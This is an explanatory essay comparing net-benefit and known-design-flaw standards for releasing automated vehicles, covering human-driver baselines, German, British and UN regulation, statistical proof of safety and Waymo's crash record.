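# Known design flaws or better than humans: two standards for deploying imperfect AI

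## The two standards and where they disagree

Computers drive taxis, read medical scans and advise people who are ill, and in each of these jobs some of their mistakes will kill people. Makers and regulators need a rule for when such a machine is safe enough to release. One widely held rule allows its release once it does less harm than the people it replaces. A rival rule forbids releasing a machine with a dangerous flaw that its maker knows about and could remove, however good the machine's average record. The two rules often agree, but they conflict when a machine is safer than people overall and still has such a flaw.

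Driving is the case with the most evidence and law. An automated vehicle is one whose computer does all the driving, at least under stated conditions. Companies already run fleets of them as driverless taxis.

### The vocabulary of risk

Safety engineers give ordinary words fixed meanings that build on one another. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the definitions in ISO 26262, an international standard for safety-related systems in road vehicles. In that standard, harm is physical injury to people, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which means risk that society's moral ideas make unacceptable in the context. ISO 26262 limits hazards to those caused by malfunctions, but a companion standard, ISO 21448, also includes dangerous behaviour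 by a vehicle in which nothing has broken. An example is a car driving past a stopped school bus because its designers never specified the situation properly.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has taken its chosen safety measures. Developers of automated vehicles cannot foresee every situation on public roads, so they can reduce this risk to a tolerable level but cannot eliminate it, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out. A law that required absolute safety could keep the technology off the road altogether, but both standards allow some residual risk.

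A rate of harm divides deaths or injuries by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, years, or people at risk. The choice of measure can change whether harm appears to rise or fall. If cheap automated taxis led people to travel much more, deaths per mile could fall while deaths per capita rose. A rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the operating conditions, meaning the places, times, weather and speeds in which an automated vehicle is allowed to drive itself. A car that drives only on dry city streets should have a lower rate than the average driver, who also drives in snow and on unlit country roads.

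### The rules stated exactly

Under the net-benefit threshold, a maker may deploy a machine once its total expected harm is below that of the humans it replaces. Let H be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause in some body of driving, and M the number that machines would cause in the same driving, under the same operating conditions. Both are expected values, that is, averages over the ways things might turn out. The rule permits release when

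M < H.

Injuries also count as harm, but deaths are enough to show the disagreement. Nidhi Kalra stated the rule plainly in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from RAND, an American policy-research organisation. Kalra wrote that it seemed sensible to allow automated vehicles on the roads once they were judged safer than the average human driver. Engineers call the driving version of the rule positive risk balance.

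The threshold permits deployment but doesn't require makers to improve safety beyond it. A maker whose machines would kill 99 people where humans kill 100 meets it, even if a cheap change would reduce the 99 to 60. The RAND commentary lists this among the drawbacks, since makers might have an incentive to build vehicles only as safe as required. Minimising deaths would require a stronger rule than M < H.

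The deontic design standard (from the Greek for duty) forbids a maker to release a machine with a known, avoidable design flaw, even if the machine does less harm overall. A known design flaw is a repeatable dangerous behaviour, traceable to the design, that the maker knows of and could remove or avoid. This excludes crashes that nobody can reproduce, defects that nobody has found, and limits that no available sensor could overcome, so the standard is much weaker than a demand for perfection. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a similar test from American product liability law, under which a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks. The word "reasonable" allows the legal test to take cost into account, whereas the deontic standard leaves open how much expense or delay a maker must accept.

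The two standards reflect an old division in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce the better result, because they breach a duty owed to someone. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) states both positions bluntly, with one side deciding by the numbers and the other holding that killing is impermissible whatever the numbers. The net-benefit threshold applies to an outcome, the yearly toll on the roads, so what the maker knew is irrelevant. The deontic standard applies to the maker's act of releasing the product, so it depends entirely on what the maker knew and what alternatives it had.

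The rules match the philosophies only loosely, though. A consequentialist might support a ban on known flaws, reasoning that makers who are allowed to offset flaws with good average performance will stop looking for them. And someone who believes in duties may think that a company able to prevent deaths has a duty to do so, and that a long delay would breach it.

Each standard can also reject a machine that the other accepts. The familiar case is a machine that performs well on average but has a known flaw. Koopman describes the reverse in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagining a city in which every automated vehicle drives about as well as a licensed 18-year-old. These cars would miss subtle cues and rely too much on quick reactions, and they could make the roads more dangerous than they are now, when most drivers are older and safer. Yet engineers might find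 no specific fault to repair, in which case the cars would fail the net-benefit threshold but pass the deontic design standard.

Existing practice leans towards examining one behaviour at a time. Carmakers tend to list hazards and reduce the risk of each until it is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen observe that nothing in ISO 26262 explicitly requires carmakers to work out the net risk of the whole vehicle. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration likewise looks for a specific defect behind a pattern of incidents, and has not historically asked whether the vehicle does less harm overall than a human driver.

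### A worked example

Take a region of 10 million people in which human drivers kill 100 people a year. Automated vehicles doing the same driving would kill 60. Of those 60 deaths, 15 would come from a single known flaw: the vehicles sometimes drive on past a school bus that has stopped to let children on or off. The victims of the flaw all come from the region's 500,000 bus-riding children. Human drivers make this mistake too, and kill 5 of the same children a year at stopped buses. The maker knows how to fix the flaw, and the fix will take six months. (The numbers are invented, though the behaviour is real enough that American regulators opened a query into 2,895 vehicles over it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).)

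Suppose the fix works completely. From the seventh month on, machines do all the driving and kill 45 people a year under every option, so the decision affects only the next six months. If the maker launches now, the expected toll in that time is 30 deaths, half the yearly 60, and 7.5 of them come from the flaw. If it waits, human drivers continue to kill at their usual rate, and the expected toll is 50 deaths, of which 2.5 are children at stopped buses.

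The net-benefit threshold permits the launch because 60 deaths a year is fewer than 100. The deontic design standard forbids it because the flaw is repeatable, known and removable. An immediate launch would save 25 people elsewhere on the roads but kill 5 more children at bus stops, so waiting would result in 20 more deaths overall.

The totals also don't show the change in who is at risk. At stopped buses, a child's yearly chance of being killed rises from 1 in 100,000 under human drivers to 3 in 100,000 under machines. If all other road deaths are spread evenly across the population, everyone's risk from other traffic drops from 0.95 to 0.45 in 100,000. A bus-riding child's total risk therefore rises from 1.95 to 3.45 in 100,000, while everyone else's falls by more than half. This is a risk transfer, meaning that total harm falls but some group is at greater risk than before. *Away from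 Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes three parties to any decision about risk: the people exposed to it, the people who benefit and the people who decide. The children are exposed to the risk, are worse off after the launch, and have not been consulted.

Critics of the net-benefit threshold like to use extreme versions of this kind of case. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a case in which total deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman imagines American road deaths falling from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, with all 10,000 victims being children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding vehicles running red lights. He expects the public to reject that outcome despite the 30,000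 lives saved. He is probably right, but the example combines several objections. The victims are children, far more children are in danger than before, the vehicles break the law, and engineers could presumably find and fix the cause.

Only that last feature matters under the deontic design standard. To isolate it, suppose the 15 people the flaw killed in the region were adults of every kind, and human drivers killed just as many of the same kinds of adults in the same way. There would then be no risk transfer and no especially vulnerable victims. The standard would still forbid release until the maker fixed the flaw, but some people who shared Koopman's reaction to the schoolchildren may find the 20 extra deaths harder to accept in this case.

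Koopman proposes treating acceptable safety as a set of constraints, all of which a vehicle must meet, rather than as a single number to minimise. One constraint is doing no more harm than comparable human drivers, and another is having no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall. Doing better on one does not make up for failing another, just as a person shut in a room cannot make up for a lack of air with more water. In effect he adopts both standards, so the vehicle in the example should not launch in the form described.

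### The option of restricted deployment

The maker could also launch only where the flaw doesn't appear. Suppose it appears in only a tenth of the region's driving, on bus routes at the hours when school buses run, and the maker leaves that tenth to human drivers until the fix is ready. If deaths not caused by the machines' flaw are spread evenly over all driving, human drivers would kill 10 people a year in that tenth, including the 5 children at stopped buses. Machines would kill nine tenths of 45, or 40.5, in the rest. The total would be 50.5 a year, or about 25 in six months.

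| Option | Deaths at stopped school buses | Other road deaths | Total in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere now | 7.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Wait for the fix | 2.5 | 47.5 | 50 |
| Launch now except where the flaw shows | 2.5 | about 23 | about 25 |

Restriction beats a full launch because the machines, though better than people on average, are worse in a tenth of the driving, where they would kill 19.5 people a year against the humans' 10. If the children's deaths came on top of an even share of all other human-caused deaths, the restricted total would be 27.5, still the lowest of the three. But once the flaw affects more than about 27 per cent of the driving, the humans who take over that part kill more people than the flaw would have, and the two standards conflict again.

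When the flaw is confined to a tenth, restricting deployment satisfies both standards. The machines that go into service do less harm than the humans they replace, and the maker has avoided the flaw, which the deontic design standard accepts instead of removing it. Arguments about early release often overlook this option. The RAND commentary mainly contrasts waiting for perfection with releasing vehicles that are safer than the average driver, and in Koopman's thought experiment every car in the country changes over at once.

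Restricting the number of vehicles is different from restricting where they drive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) recommends small pilot fleets to build confidence in a design whose safety is still uncertain. A pilot covering 1 per cent of all driving in the region would cut the expected deaths from the flaw to fewer than 0.1 in six months. But it would save almost nobody (total deaths would be 49.8), and the cars would still drive past stopped buses.

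A restriction on operating conditions also has to work in practice. A human driver notices when the weather or the road has become too difficult, but an automated vehicle has to detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for, which Koopman and Widen regard as one of the harder problems in the field. If a vehicle's defect is in recognizing stopped school buses, it might not be able to follow an instruction to keep away from them. Limits on when and where the vehicle operates are more reliable because the operator can check them against a clock and a map.

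In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxis of Alphabet's Waymo from freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that rides on ordinary streets continued, and that the department wanted proof that the cars could reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it would reopen the freeways to them. The department acted on a recurring behaviour regardless of the cars' average safety, and its remedy was to keep them out of the conditions in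 which the behaviour occurred.

The same case shows why a fix shouldn't be assumed to work. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones and recalled almost 4,000 vehicles for the fault in June. It resumed freeway service later in the year, and the cars drove into another closure. If the restriction in the school-bus example had ended after six months because the maker said the flaw was fixed, but the flaw was still there, the risk to the children would have returned to 3 in 100,000.

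### Why this is not the trolley problem

Public discussion of automated vehicles has focused on a different dilemma, the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. In the version for cars, the question is whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable. Roff argues that this misdescribes how the vehicles work, since their software makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty, never a single choice with known results. Koopman and Widen expect such crashes to be a small fraction of the total in the near term. As a simple interim rule, they suggest that once harm to someone looks likely, the car may brake or steer to reduce it, but not in a way that endangers a person who was not already in its path.

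Crashes caused by the school-bus flaw are avoidable, because a vehicle without the flaw would stop and hit nobody. In both questions, someone trades one set of deaths for another. But in the release decision, that someone is a company or a regulator with months to look for other options, which the bystander at the tram switch doesn't have.

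## Better than which human driver

Applying the comparison M < H requires deciding which human drivers H describes. H varies with the driver, the road, the weather and the car. German, British and United Nations bodies have each had to choose a human baseline, but they have left much of the choice open.

### The German rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives to write ethical rules for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules. Rule 2 introduced the idea of positive risk balance. It bars the state from licensing automated systems unless they can be expected to cause less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under rule 3, the state is responsible for licensing and monitoring, and "technologically unavoidable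 residual risks" are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road if the balance is fundamentally positive.

These rules require more than the net-benefit threshold, though people often cite them as its source. Rule 2 makes lower harm a necessary condition for a licence, whereas the threshold treats it as sufficient. Rule 3 comes closer to giving permission, but only for risks that technology cannot avoid, and a known design flaw is avoidable by definition. Under rule 5, makers should prevent accidents wherever practically possible, including by limiting the vehicles to traffic they can handle. The vehicle that drives past stopped school buses would satisfy rule 2, but rule 3 wouldn't excuse its flaw, and rule 5 would support launching it only where the flaw doesn't appear.

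The commission's rule 6 gives the other side some support. It allows that introducing automated driving may be "socially and ethically mandated" if it can reduce harm, so a regulator who delays a safer vehicle has to justify that decision too. The commission doesn't explain how to weigh this against rule 5. In practice, positive risk balance, the simplest part of the report, has had the most influence. Koopman and Widen write that the German car industry in particular has taken it as its guide to acceptable safety.

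### Comparing like with like

The rules contain no formula. Koopman and Widen argue that a fair comparison needs a weighted average of the harm in different kinds of driving, and one can write that out as follows. Divide driving into kinds, such as dry motorways by day or wet city streets at night, and number them i. Let wᵢ be the share of the automated vehicles' miles that falls in kind i. Let mᵢₛ be the machines' crashes of severity s per mile in that kind of driving, and hᵢₛ the human drivers' crashes. Finally, let vₛ be the weight given to a crash of severity s. The risk balance is positive when

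Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ vₛ mᵢₛ < Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ vₛ hᵢₛ.

Both sides of the comparison use the automated vehicles' own mix of roads and conditions, because ignoring that mix can reverse the answer. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. If human drivers kill 0.4 people per 100 million miles on the safe type and 2 on the dangerous type, and drive equal distances on both, their average is 1.2. An automated vehicle that drives only on the safe roads and kills 0.8 people per 100 million miles has a death rate a third lower than the human average, but twice that of human drivers on the same roads.

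The severity weights are a value judgement and can't be derived from crash data alone. A regulator who counts only deaths sets every other weight to zero, while one who also counts injuries has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

Companies have started to build such baselines. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues at Waymo (2025) used police crash reports and mileage data from four American states to calculate human crash rates for several cities. They separated freeways from ordinary streets and broke the rates down by severity and type of crash. Weather, light, the driver's age and the kind of victim matter too, but each further division leaves fewer crashes to count in each group. Koopman and Widen note that a very large safety margin, perhaps tenfold, would let analysts ignore the minor factors. But requiring that margin would also keep out vehicles that are safer than human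 drivers by a smaller amount.

Matching the conditions too strictly is also a mistake. If a motorway system never exceeds 130 kilometres an hour, a baseline that covers only human driving below that speed leaves out the crashes people have at 180, which the system would prevent by not going that fast. The baseline should cover the trips that the system takes over, including the parts that people would have driven differently.

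### Four candidate drivers

To calculate hᵢₛ, we still have to choose which human drivers' crashes to count. The simplest choice is the average driver, based on everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers. An unimpaired driver is sober and rested but may still be looking at a phone. A competent and careful driver also pays attention and follows the rules. The most demanding choice is a driver who is never at fault in a crash.

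In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) worked out how far apart some of these benchmarks are. The data came from an American study that fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers and recorded about 30 million miles of driving over three years. Analysts coded what the drivers were doing before 905 crashes and in 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. The samples are essential because measuring the danger of distraction requires knowing how often people drive distracted without crashing.

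Goodall's reference point is the "model driver", who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Model driving accounted for 12.3 per cent of the crashes. Goodall calculated its share of all driving from the figures for distraction, which was present in 68.3 per cent of crashes and 51.93 per cent of ordinary driving, and was already known to double the crash rate relative to model driving. That puts model driving at 18.7 per cent of all driving, so the crash rate for driving as a whole is 0.187 / 0.123, or about 1.5, times the rate for model driving. Dividing the overall rate of 20.2 crashes per million miles by 1.5 gives about 13.5 for the model driver. The same method gives rates for drivers who meet only one of the conditions.

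| Driving included | Crashes per 100 million miles | Reduction from all driving |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 | none |
| Sober | 2,010 | 0.5% |
| Rested | 2,007 | 0.6% |
| Free of any impairment | 1,954 | 3% |
| Cautious | 1,479 | 27% |
| Attentive | 1,350 | 33% |
| Model driver | 1,347 | 33% |
| With a child in the rear seat | 673 | 67% |

Removing impaired driving hardly changes the permitted crash rate, while removing inattention lowers it by a third. However, these rates include crashes of every size, down to low-speed bumps that do no damage. Drunk drivers cause a much larger share of deaths than of bumps, so the gap between the average driver and the sober driver is probably much wider for fatal crashes. The last row shows that people can do even better than the model driver. Drivers with a child in the back crash half as often, although they may also be choosing easier trips.

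Goodall objects to the average driver as a standard because a vehicle that only matches the average is, statistically, "somewhere between drunk and sober". Society tolerates some of this risk, since governments mostly don't require devices that stop drunk people from starting their cars, though they could. But police still arrest drunk drivers, and Goodall thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce a machine with the crash rate of someone who occasionally breaks the law.

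A defender of the net-benefit threshold can reasonably reply that drunk drivers are on the road and do kill people. In the earlier example of a region where human drivers kill 100 people a year, model drivers would kill 67 if Goodall's one-third gap held for deaths, though these data can't establish that it does. A machine that would kill 80 is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the model driver, and keeping it off the road would lead to 20 more deaths a year. If the aim is to minimise deaths, the right baseline is therefore whoever the machine actually replaces.

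That reply depends on who switches to the machine. A machine that crashes 1,800 times per 100 million miles is 11 per cent better than the average driver but 34 per cent worse than the model driver. If careful people are the first to give up driving, crashes will rise, even though the machine is safer than the average driver. A driverless taxi may also replace a professional driver, who ought to be sober and attentive, or a bus trip. So the average driver is the right baseline only if the people who switch are typical, and a higher baseline offers some protection when nobody knows who will switch.

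Read literally, a standard based on the driver who never causes a crash would not allow a fleet to cause any. Many people meet that standard over a lifetime, but a large fleet drives more in a week than a person does in a lifetime. Goodall makes a similar point about proposals to match the safest one per cent of drivers. Crashes are so rare that a large group of drivers has none on record, so a machine held to their level might never be permitted to crash, even though other people would still drive into it.

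### Which car the human is driving

A baseline also has to specify which car the human drives. An automated vehicle is usually new and well equipped, whereas the typical human driver in Koopman and Widen's illustration has a cheaper, 12-year-old model. New cars often have automatic emergency braking, which brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, whether a person or a computer is driving.

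Suppose that over a given distance, a group of human drivers would kill 100 people in the existing mix of cars and 80 in new cars with automatic braking, while computers driving those new cars would kill 90. The automated cars would cause 10 per cent fewer deaths than the existing cars, but 12.5 per cent more than the same new cars driven by people. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, meaning that a safety feature reduces harm and the maker then adds automation that cancels part of the reduction.

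They have some evidence that a good overall record can hide a harmful feature. By their account, *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimates that early users of one automation feature had 11 per cent more crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustment. They say the cars were still much safer than the American fleet as a whole, which mostly lacked their safety equipment. The feature needed constant human supervision, and people supervise machines badly, so the finding is weak evidence about vehicles that drive with nobody at the wheel.

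How much a risk subsidy matters depends on what people would otherwise have driven. The launch saves 10 lives if they would have kept their old cars, but causes 10 more deaths if they would have bought the new car anyway and driven it themselves. The maker can also sell the car with automatic braking and hold back the computer driver until it improves, which would bring deaths down to 80. Comparing the automated vehicle with the existing fleet leaves out that option. The fleet is also getting safer as automatic braking spreads to ordinary cars, so an automated vehicle that passes today could fail in a few years without getting any worse.

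### What Britain has chosen so far

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. They consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), every respondent agreed the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In their final report of January 2022, the Commissions recommended that ministers choose and publish a standard.

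The Commissions had also asked whether to add a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, the idea behind ALARP. Under that duty, a maker that had already beaten the human baseline would still have had to make any cheap improvement it could.

The British government of the day favoured the competent and careful driver as the standard. The law already applied this standard to people, since a motorist commits careless driving by falling below what would be expected of such a driver. In the government's consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that machines could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

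Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. The first is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The second is that roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them, which is a positive risk balance for the whole country. A vehicle could meet the first aim but not the second if, for instance, it drove as well as a careful person but its passengers would otherwise have taken trains or buses. Neither aim includes a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable.

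The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" careful and competent driving. In a draft statement issued for consultation in June 2026, the Department proposed "equivalent" as a minimum. It rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one or said how to measure it, and many of the behaviours that respondents suggested for the higher level were the same as those for the lower. It also feared that going beyond the planned UN rules would delay the vehicles and their expected benefits. Some respondents thought the proposed level was unambitious for machines that don't get tired.

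The Department also declined to set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large fleets yet, so the Department expects too little data for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. Police collision records have been unreliable in some regions, which weakens local comparisons. Collision figures also become available only after the vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

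The draft describes how a good driver behaves. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the vehicle's operating conditions. The Department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve. That may not follow, because an examiner who watches for good behaviour might pass every car in Koopman's imagined city of 18-year-old drivers, and casualties there could still rise. The yearly monitoring that the Act requires would eventually reveal the problem, but only after people had been harmed.

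Two of the draft principles concern the baseline. Under principle 10, any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. That is close to Goodall's model driver, so the British standard would be well above the average driver's. The principle doesn't mention the age or equipment of the human driver's car, which leaves room for a risk subsidy unless officials read "circumstances" broadly. Under principle 6, which deals with risk transfer, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is weaker than the Department's statement elsewhere in the document that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, because it covers only disproportionate increases.

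All of this was still a proposal in June 2026. The Department asked whether people agreed with the level of the standard, the use of behaviours and each principle. It had not yet consulted on the details of how it would authorise vehicles, and was still developing the measures for judging the fleet each year.

### The UN regulation

The new international rules use the same wording that Britain proposes. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, approved a regulation on automated driving systems. It covers driverless vehicles and systems that let drivers look away from the road but may prompt them to take over (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). As a general concept, it requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Makers must also show that the system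 poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation therefore combines a human baseline with the test that carmakers usually apply to one hazard at a time.

The regulation requires the maker to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The safety case must show that the vehicle meets the human baseline, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests. Before the vote, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), American carmakers' trade association, objected that the draft neither defined the competent and careful driver nor explained how anyone would verify that a machine was equivalent. The association preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. It also objected to a clause under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors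 can be obscured, other people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop. That clause comes close to the standard of the driver who is never at fault in an accident. The association nevertheless supported adopting the regulation.

The industry has an interest in vague duties, but it is right that the phrase doesn't yet correspond to a number. Draft UN guidance reflects this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one version, under which makers should explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine several methods, and no single approach is presumed better. Two makers could therefore meet the same regulation using different baselines. The guidance was due to go back to the UN working party in September 2026.

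For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. European Union rules already compare automated vehicles with a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle", and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to measure that. Expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving, which researchers use to work out acceptable ranges of driver behaviour. The method would need many more sessions to cover Europe's different driving cultures. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, wants the standard set above the level of safety that people already achieve in recent local accident data, because it says automated driving should help the EU meet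 its road safety targets.

The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, one of them a 1958 agreement. More than half of its 62 parties voted, all in favour, and a vehicle approved in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

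The United States, China and Canada are not parties to the 1958 agreement and voted under a 1998 treaty, which does not oblige countries to recognise one another's approvals. Each must first write the rules into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all or part of the text, or give written notice that it cannot. American vehicle safety standards must by law be objective and measurable, so the undefined human driver is likely to be one of the harder parts of the text to adopt there.

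## What a safety record can prove

Once a regulator chooses a human baseline, someone has to find out whether the machine does less harm. The obvious measure is deaths per mile, but deaths are rare. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every person killed on the roads, so a fleet could cover tens of millions of miles without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

### How many miles a proof takes

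In 2016, two researchers at RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. Their simplest case is a fleet with no deaths at all. Treat each mile as an independent trial with the same small probability F of a death. The chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Now let F be the human death rate, and choose n so that this chance is 5 per cent. A fleet no safer than human drivers would get through n miles without a death at most one time in twenty, so a fleet that does it is safer than human drivers with 95 per cent confidence. For any level of confidence C, the condition is

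(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C,

and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when F is this small, the logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F. The fleet therefore needs 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

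A fleet must drive more miles to show that it beats a stricter baseline. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* cites an estimate by Koopman that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths. A fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than those drivers.

These figures are minimums, because a single death raises the required 275 million miles to about 435 million. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers can also fail the test through bad luck, since it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and has only a 22 per cent chance of none.

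Measuring the death rate itself takes far longer. The number of deaths in a given mileage varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number. A fleet expected to have 4 deaths could easily have 2 or 6, while one expected to have 100 will usually have between 90 and 110. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

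A modest improvement is just as hard to demonstrate. If h is the human death rate per mile and m the machines' rate, the miles needed are roughly

n = m × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (h − m)².

Using 1.645 in the formula limits the risk of declaring an improvement that isn't there to 5 per cent, and using 0.842 limits the risk of missing a real one to 20 per cent. For vehicles that are 20 per cent safer than people, n is about 11 billion miles. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, smaller gaps take many more miles to detect, and a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles.

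| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large improvements are much easier to detect. If vehicles cut deaths by 80 per cent, detecting the improvement would take about 580 million miles of driving, according to an exact version of the calculation.

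Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release, and recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot fleets as supplements. Their calculation understated the problem because it treated the human death rate as fixed and known, when it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a later proposal by RAND researchers to measure "roadmanship", the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to those that others create. Such a measure might use the time left before a collision, or sudden acceleration and braking. Near misses and hard braking are common enough to measure quickly, but someone would still have to show that they predict deaths.

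### The crash record so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, has now driven enough miles to settle some of these questions for injuries.

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because automated-vehicle companies had to report every crash, however minor, to the federal government, while people often don't report even serious ones. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They included doubtful cases, which counts against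 Waymo, and excluded freeways, where its driverless cars did not yet operate.

That left 64 Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Both rates include every vehicle involved, whoever was at fault.

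Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48, but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the Austin result is almost no evidence either way.

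Waymo's own published comparison, which also excludes freeways, covered 271.3 million driverless miles in those four areas and Atlanta by June 2026. In Austin, where the company had driven 21 million miles by then, it reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.25.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
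| With an injury (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| With an injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| With a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two analyses give nearly the same reduction in injury crashes but use different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is two and a half times as high as the institute's, partly because it includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also counts minor injuries that the institute's researchers thought nobody would have reported. The comparison least favourable to Waymo uses its own figure for its cars (0.67) and the institute's figure for human drivers (1.49). It is unfair to Waymo but still gives a reduction of 55 per cent.

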